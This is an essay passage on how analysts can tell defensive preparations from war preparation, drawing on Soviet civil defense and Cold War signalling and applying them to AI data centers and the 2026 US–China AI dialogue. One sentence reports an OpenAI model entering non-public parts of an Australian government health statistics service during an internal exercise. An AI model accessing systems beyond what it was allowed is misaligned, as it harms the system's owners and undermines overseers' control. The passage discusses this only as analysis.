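*Superintelligence Strategy* raises a further difficulty because it also asks governments to protect the files that hold a trained model's abilities from theft by terrorists. The same security would also keep out spies. A government could perhaps defend against criminals while leaving a superpower's intelligence service able to look in, but officials would find that choice hard to defend in public. Even building far from cities is ambiguous, since a government hiding a project would also choose a remote site.

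Robert Jervis classed hardening missile silos as defensive because it protects the ability to retaliate. A hardened data center could be more like a silo or a sheltered city, depending on what runs inside it. If it hosts the systems that repair the power grid, an attack on it would disable a defense. If it trains a model meant to dominate rivals, protecting it removes the restraint that MAIM relies on. The same data center could do both in the same week, and satellite photographs would not show what it was running.

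### Where the Soviet comparison fails

Soviet blast shelters were useful only in a war, but cyber defenses also protect against peacetime crime and accidents. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, to shut it for several days. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights. An electricity company that hardened its network after such events would have a clear reason unrelated to war. Automated repair carries a risk similar to the CrowdStrike failure, because a bad correction can spread as fast as a good one.

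Private companies own most American infrastructure and buy protection to avoid losses, so their choices reveal little about a president's plans. The Soviet state made every factory director a chief of civil defense. China is somewhere between the two. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists cyber militia units inside state telecommunications companies and the private security company Qihoo 360. Some Chinese technology companies have reportedly filled their militia units with sales staff to avoid losing engineers to training, which suggests they do not see themselves as part of a war effort. An American observer could still find it hard to separate a Chinese company's defenses from the army's.

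Software repair can also protect a rival. If an American AI system finds a flaw in a program used around the world and the program's maintainers publish a fix, Chinese hospitals and power stations can install it too. Soviet shelters offered Americans no such protection. A fix kept for one country's own networks would be more like a shelter, and the flaw could still be used to attack everyone else.

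The last difference makes hardening more threatening than Soviet civil defense was. The Soviet Union never rehearsed the evacuation of a large city, whereas power grid operators face intruders every day and learn from each attempt. A government with good records of those attempts would have better reason to trust its defenses than Brezhnev had, although criminals and spies do not test a grid as hard as a rival state would on the first day of a war.

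## Telling insurance from war preparation

An analyst who finds shelters, vaccine stocks or a hardened power grid in a rival country can explain them in two ways. They may be insurance, meant to protect people if a war or disaster happens. Or they may be war preparation, meaning the government intends to start a war, or to take risks that could start one, because it expects to survive.

Governments hope to win even the wars they are trying to avoid, so evidence of that hope does not settle whether civil defense is insurance or war preparation. In a public report in 1978, the CIA stated that if war came, Soviet leaders wanted their country to end up "in a stronger postwar position than its adversaries". It also judged that civil defense would not embolden them. The two statements are compatible, but the first, quoted alone, would have seemed to give official support to the alarm.

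### Seven tests

Evidence helps distinguish insurance from war preparation only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Several of the signs that alarmed Americans in the 1970s were about equally likely under both.

Spending is the easiest test to apply, but low spending is only modest evidence of harmless intentions. A government relying on shelters and evacuation to survive a war would presumably pay for enough of them to work, and the parts of the Soviet program that the CIA could price cost less than 1 percent of the defense budget. But evacuation, which would have saved the most lives, cost almost nothing until someone ordered it, and a leader who overrated a cheap program could still gamble on it. High spending is weak evidence of aggressive intentions too, since Switzerland spent far more per person than the Soviet Union did. AI may weaken the test further, because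 if software can find flaws or design vaccines cheaply, a large gain in protection would barely show in a budget.

Realistic exercises are a better guide to intent. A leader who intended to rely on an evacuation would want to test it, while a government that only wanted insurance could leave its plan untested for years. A full rehearsal is also expensive and hard to hide, so the lack of any sign that a large Soviet city rehearsed by moving its people counts against war preparation. A rehearsal would be weaker evidence for it, because countries also rehearse for natural disasters. Japan holds large drills every September because it has earthquakes. The test hardly works at all for power grids and computer networks, because their operators practice every day against criminals.

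A sudden acceleration in civil defense is evidence that a government expects war, but weak evidence about who will start it. It could mean that the government has a date in mind for an attack, but a government that fears being attacked will also hurry. Sweden revived its civil defense planning after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and few people thought Sweden was planning an invasion. The CIA described the Soviet program as "not a crash effort" and found wide variations between areas and years, as one would expect from a bureaucracy with no deadline. However, a patient aggressor could also build slowly.

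Shelters help an attacker only if his weapons can first destroy most of what the victim would fire back. An analyst can estimate how much retaliation would remain after a first strike and whether the shelters could withstand it. This test easily rules out preparation for nuclear war by small states such as Switzerland, which has shelter places for its whole population but no missiles with which to start one. It is much less useful for judging a superpower, which has offensive weapons whatever its plans. The result also depends on estimates of missile accuracy, which American analysts in the 1970s got badly wrong.

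Protecting leaders before the public is an ambiguous sign of war preparation. The Soviet Union had bunker space for nearly all its leaders and shelter for only a small part of its urban population, and leaders who protect themselves first may worry less about what a war would do to everyone else. But a government that wants only to deter an attack also needs commanders who would survive to order retaliation. The United States also built shelters for its leaders, including a secret bunker for Congress beneath the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia, built around 1960 and revealed to the public only in 1992. A better sign of war preparation is protection against an attack that only the protected country could make. Vaccinating soldiers against a disease that no other country is known to possess would be far more alarming than digging a bunker.

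Secrecy is weak evidence of war preparation unless the analyst considers what is being hidden. Governments have good reason to hide the location of a command post or the details of a network's defenses, because an enemy could use them. Hiding the existence or purpose of a whole program is harder to justify. But openness doesn't rule out war preparation. Soviet officials printed civil defense textbooks in huge numbers while keeping the deep complexes under Moscow secret. The CIA thought one aim of the program was to convince potential enemies that they could not win, which would be a reason to publicize it.

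A government has an ordinary reason to run a program that is useful in peacetime, just as an electricity company does to protect itself from ransomware. But peacetime usefulness cannot prove that a program is innocent, because a government planning a war would also repair its grid and would welcome the peacetime justification. Biopreparat did real medical work, which helped to conceal its weapons. Analysts learn more from the parts of a program that have no peacetime use, such as a vaccine against an organism that exists only in a military laboratory.

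### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how several of these signs combine. If p is the chance of war preparation before a new piece of evidence, a is how likely that evidence would be if the government were preparing for war, and b is how likely it would be if the government were buying insurance, the new chance is:

p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

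The numbers below are illustrative. They start from a 20 percent chance that Soviet civil defense was war preparation.

| Evidence | Likelihood if preparing for war (a) | Likelihood if buying insurance (b) | Chance of war preparation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters and manuals | 0.95 | 0.8 | 23 percent |
| No full evacuation drills | 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 percent |
| Little industrial dispersal | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4 percent |

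Shelters and manuals are weak evidence of whether a government is preparing for war or insuring against it, because either kind of government would probably have them. The missing drills and concentrated factories are much stronger evidence against Soviet war preparation, because a government that expected to fight would have had strong reasons to hold drills and disperse its factories. The CIA found that Soviet planners had even filled the open ground at fuel depots with more storage tanks, which meant that one explosion could destroy more fuel.

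The calculation also shows where the two sides of the 1970s debate disagreed. Team B thought that a government that accepted its own vulnerability would not bother with shelters, which amounts to assuming that shelters are unlikely if the motive is insurance. If b in the top row were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the shelters alone would raise the chance of war preparation from 20 to 70 percent. The best reason to reject such a low figure is that Sweden and Switzerland both built extensive shelters without any plan to attack.

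The starting estimate also matters. Someone who began at 80 percent and accepted every likelihood in the table would still end at 40 percent. T. K. Jones would have disputed the lower rows, because he thought the Soviet Union had probably prepared in ways that Americans could not see. If missing evidence is equally likely under both explanations, the estimate stays at 23 percent. That assumption is hard to accept for evacuating a whole city or building a giant truck factory, since both would be visible.

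Multiplying the effects in this way assumes that, once we know which explanation is true, learning that there were no drills would not change the probability that industry was concentrated. That assumption is doubtful here, because Soviet officials who hated disrupting production would have avoided both holding evacuation drills and scattering factories, whether or not the leadership wanted to prepare for war. If the two findings had the same cause, the second would add nothing and the estimate would remain at 10 percent. A fair estimate from these illustrative numbers is therefore between 4 and 10 percent.

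### Planning for the worst case and believing it

A careful planner may still prepare for a 4 percent chance that the Soviet Union is preparing for war. Suppose that keeping more submarines safely at sea costs $1 billion a year, and that lacking them would cost the equivalent of $100 billion if the Soviet Union were preparing for war. The expected loss without them is $4 billion, so they are worth the money, as they would be at any probability above 1 percent. But paying for them does not make war preparation a more likely explanation, so an official can favor the submarines while believing that Moscow is probably buying insurance.

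In the 1970s, the CIA labeled its calculation of Soviet casualties a worst case for American retaliation, but a reader who saw only the result, casualties in the low tens of millions, could easily mistake it for a forecast.

In January 1978, CIA analysts considered releasing their findings on Soviet civil defense as a summary in the secretary of defense's annual report. A CIA memorandum warned that a summary would be "much more subject to misinterpretation" than the full study, and that the Pentagon might give the findings a meaning the analysts had not intended. The annual report has to justify defense spending, which is harder to do if a threat is probably not real.

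Team B's assignment carried the same risk. The experiment was a sensible way to check an estimate, and the data could support a more threatening conclusion. But the team's report presented that conclusion as a finding rather than a possibility, and condemned the official analysts for missing it.

The best argument for worst-case reading is that the two mistakes are not equally bad. A government that wrongly suspects its rival wastes money, but one that wrongly trusts its rival may be defeated. It may not have time to recover, because weapons take years to build while a rival's intentions can change in months. Americans also had some reason to distrust reassuring estimates. In "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that Pentagon forecasts in the 1960s had mostly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. An outsider who assumed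 the worst about Soviet biology would also have been right, as later revelations about Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons program, showed.

The argument is weaker than it looks because wrongly suspecting a rival can do much more harm than wasting money. If Washington had treated a Soviet evacuation as proof of a coming attack, it might have struck first against a government that was only frightened. The KGB's search for warning signs created the same danger of a mistaken first strike by Moscow. Suspicion also made estimates worse. For example, American figures for Soviet missile accuracy moved further from the truth after Team B's criticism. If both governments reason this way, each will see the other's precautions as new evidence of war preparation.

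The planner should therefore prefer precautions that work whichever explanation is true. More submarines at sea protect American retaliation without making Soviet missiles easier to destroy, so they are a good response to a 4 percent chance. More accurate missiles aimed at Soviet silos might also help if the alarm were justified, but they would give a frightened Soviet government a stronger reason to fire early.

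### Signals that cost something

The defending government can also try to make its intentions easier to judge. Announcing peaceful intentions achieves little, since an aggressor would make the same announcement. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, therefore concentrates on costly signals, which are gestures that an untrustworthy government would hesitate to make because it would lose too much by making them.

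Suppose a government values a rival's trust at 10 units. A press release costs almost nothing, so every government would issue one. Now suppose that immunizing the rival's population against a disease would cost an honest government 2 units in doses and staff, while a government that planned to spread the disease would lose 50 units because its weapon would no longer work. Only the honest government would make the offer. If trust is worth more to an aggressor, who could exploit a rival that had relaxed, the aggressor's loss would have to exceed that higher value for the offer to remain a reliable signal.

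Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy 1,846 intermediate-range missiles in exchange for 846 American ones, withdrew from Afghanistan, and announced in December 1988 that it would cut its forces by 500,000 troops. These steps would have badly weakened a government planning to attack Western Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev's talk of peace was weaker evidence of his intentions, because similar language had been common in Soviet speeches for decades.

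In "Realists as Optimists" (1994), the political scientist Charles Glaser described three ways a state can show that it wants only security. It can agree to limit offensive weapons, rely on defensive ones even when offensive ones would serve it better, or unilaterally hold fewer forces than it thinks it needs. Resilience is hard to place in this scheme because, between nuclear rivals, protecting one's own population can count as offensive. Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States should not try to develop the ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack, partly because trying would strain relations with China.

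A government can accept that advice about missile defenses, but it can hardly leave its people exposed to influenza or ransomware to reassure a rival, and the rival would gain little if it did. It therefore needs to find ways of protecting people that an aggressor would be reluctant to copy.

### What a defending government can offer

A government can publish its plans and budgets. This helps most when it includes facts that others can check, because a government that makes false statements then risks exposure by a defector, a journalist or a visitor. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports and expanded them in 1991. The reports cover high-security laboratories, biodefense programs, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and past work on weapons.

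These confidence-building reports show the limits of disclosure without checks. For most of their history, fewer than half of the members filed them, and nobody verifies the contents. The Soviet Union filed reports in the late 1980s while Biopreparat was still working on weapons, and the United States left out the secret projects that the press revealed in 2001. A government can mislead simply by omitting things. A long run of consistent reports from a country with a free press and an inquisitive legislature is better evidence, mainly because so many people could have exposed a lie.

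Invited observers can establish what is happening in one place on one day. Germany let foreign experts visit its army's microbiology institute in Munich in 2016. But the host usually chooses the sites and dates, so it can clean a laboratory or move equipment before the visitors arrive. Biopreparat's managers tried to conceal their work from British and American visitors in 1991, but the visitors left more suspicious. A visit is more convincing when the guests can choose the building and talk to junior staff. In a data center, even free access would prove little unless the visitors could examine what the computers had been running.

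Sharing protection removes part of the advantage that a rival fears, but it does not prove defensive intent. From 1958 the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine to the international campaign that eradicated the disease, while its military was turning smallpox into a weapon. Most of the doses went to poorer countries rather than to the United States, the likely target. Eradication also allowed governments to stop vaccinating, which left later generations without immunity. A rival should therefore ask whether its own people end up protected, and against which strains, because a government could share a vaccine for an old strain and keep the vaccine for a modified one.

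A government that reports every software flaw it finds gives up the chance to use those flaws to break into foreign networks, which a state planning an attack would be reluctant to do. But such a state could report most flaws and keep a few secret. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, and warned the company only after hackers had stolen the tool it used. That tool later helped to spread the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. A rival may also suspect that a software fix contains a hidden entry point. Letting outside experts read the code reduces that suspicion, and AI could help them read it faster.

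A promise to share protection later is much less convincing than sharing it now. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, President Reagan offered to share the missile defenses he hoped to build. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not share even milking machines.

A government can also avoid sudden surges in a crisis by filling its stockpiles in quiet years and announcing drills in advance. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, European and North American states agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving 13,000 troops or more, and governments could apply the same rule to large evacuation drills. Unusual activity without notice would then stand out. This signal is hard to keep up, because an honest government that avoids a surge gives up protection when its people need it most. An aggressor can also cheat by preparing early or by describing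 its preparations as routine, as Chuykov suggested in recommending that people be moved out of cities quietly.

Putting a civilian agency in charge is the cheapest of these measures and the easiest to fake. It helps if the agency has a public budget and its staff can speak to foreign colleagues. But Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, was nominally civilian, and the KGB put FEMA, a civilian agency, at the top of its list of civil defense warning signs.

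### Talks on civil defense that led nowhere

When Secretary of State Vance visited Moscow in March 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up working groups on several arms control subjects, including civil defense. They never reached an agreement on civil defense.

The CIA explained in a January 1978 memorandum why Moscow might hesitate to accept limits on civil defense. Soviet leaders apparently believed they were ahead, so under limits they would have given up more than the Americans.

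An agreement would also have been hard to verify. Satellite images could show some new shelters, but an evacuation plan consists of lists and assignments and relies on ordinary trains and buses. Either side could have promised to abandon its plan and kept the documents. Talks could still have led to notice of large drills, or some explanation of why shelter building had sped up in the late 1960s and then slowed. An honest government would have given up little by sharing this information, although neither side would have learned what the other's leaders believed.

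### The US–China AI dialogue

Washington and Beijing now have a forum in which they could exchange similar information about AI. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they announced another exchange by November and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says the governments had set the second round for November 27.

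The channel would be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan, officials in Beijing might take it for the start of a war. As of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or which incidents they would report, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

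A government also cannot report incidents it does not know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government might stay silent because a company had not told it about an incident, and its rival might suspect concealment.

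A prompt warning that matches the records on the victim's computers would be some evidence of an accident, and a history of accurate warnings would make the next one more believable. But an attacker could also describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident, or report small incidents accurately to gain trust and then hide a large one. The victim can learn from its records what an intruder did, but rarely whether anyone ordered it.

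The dialogue does not yet address suspicion of defensive programs. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's stated aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn of serious incidents. His list does not include vaccines, stockpiles or protected networks. Based on the Cold War cases, the two governments could add notice of large biodefense exercises or a routine for sharing software fixes, though neither has proposed this.

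Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. This is a weak signal by Kydd's standard, because neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise, and a commander could let software choose the targets and still comply by having an officer press the button.

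Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through foreign data centers. Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A Chinese official could fairly ask, as Gorbachev did about missile defense, how much protection a country with such rules would share.

The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese military officers discussed crisis communications in Washington on November 2 and 3, and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air in Shanghai later that month. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but progress was slow. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States was not trying to strangle China, but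 insisted on a favorable balance of power in the region. China stores oil partly in case of an American blockade, and Colby's speech gives Beijing little reason to store less because the United States gave up nothing by making it.
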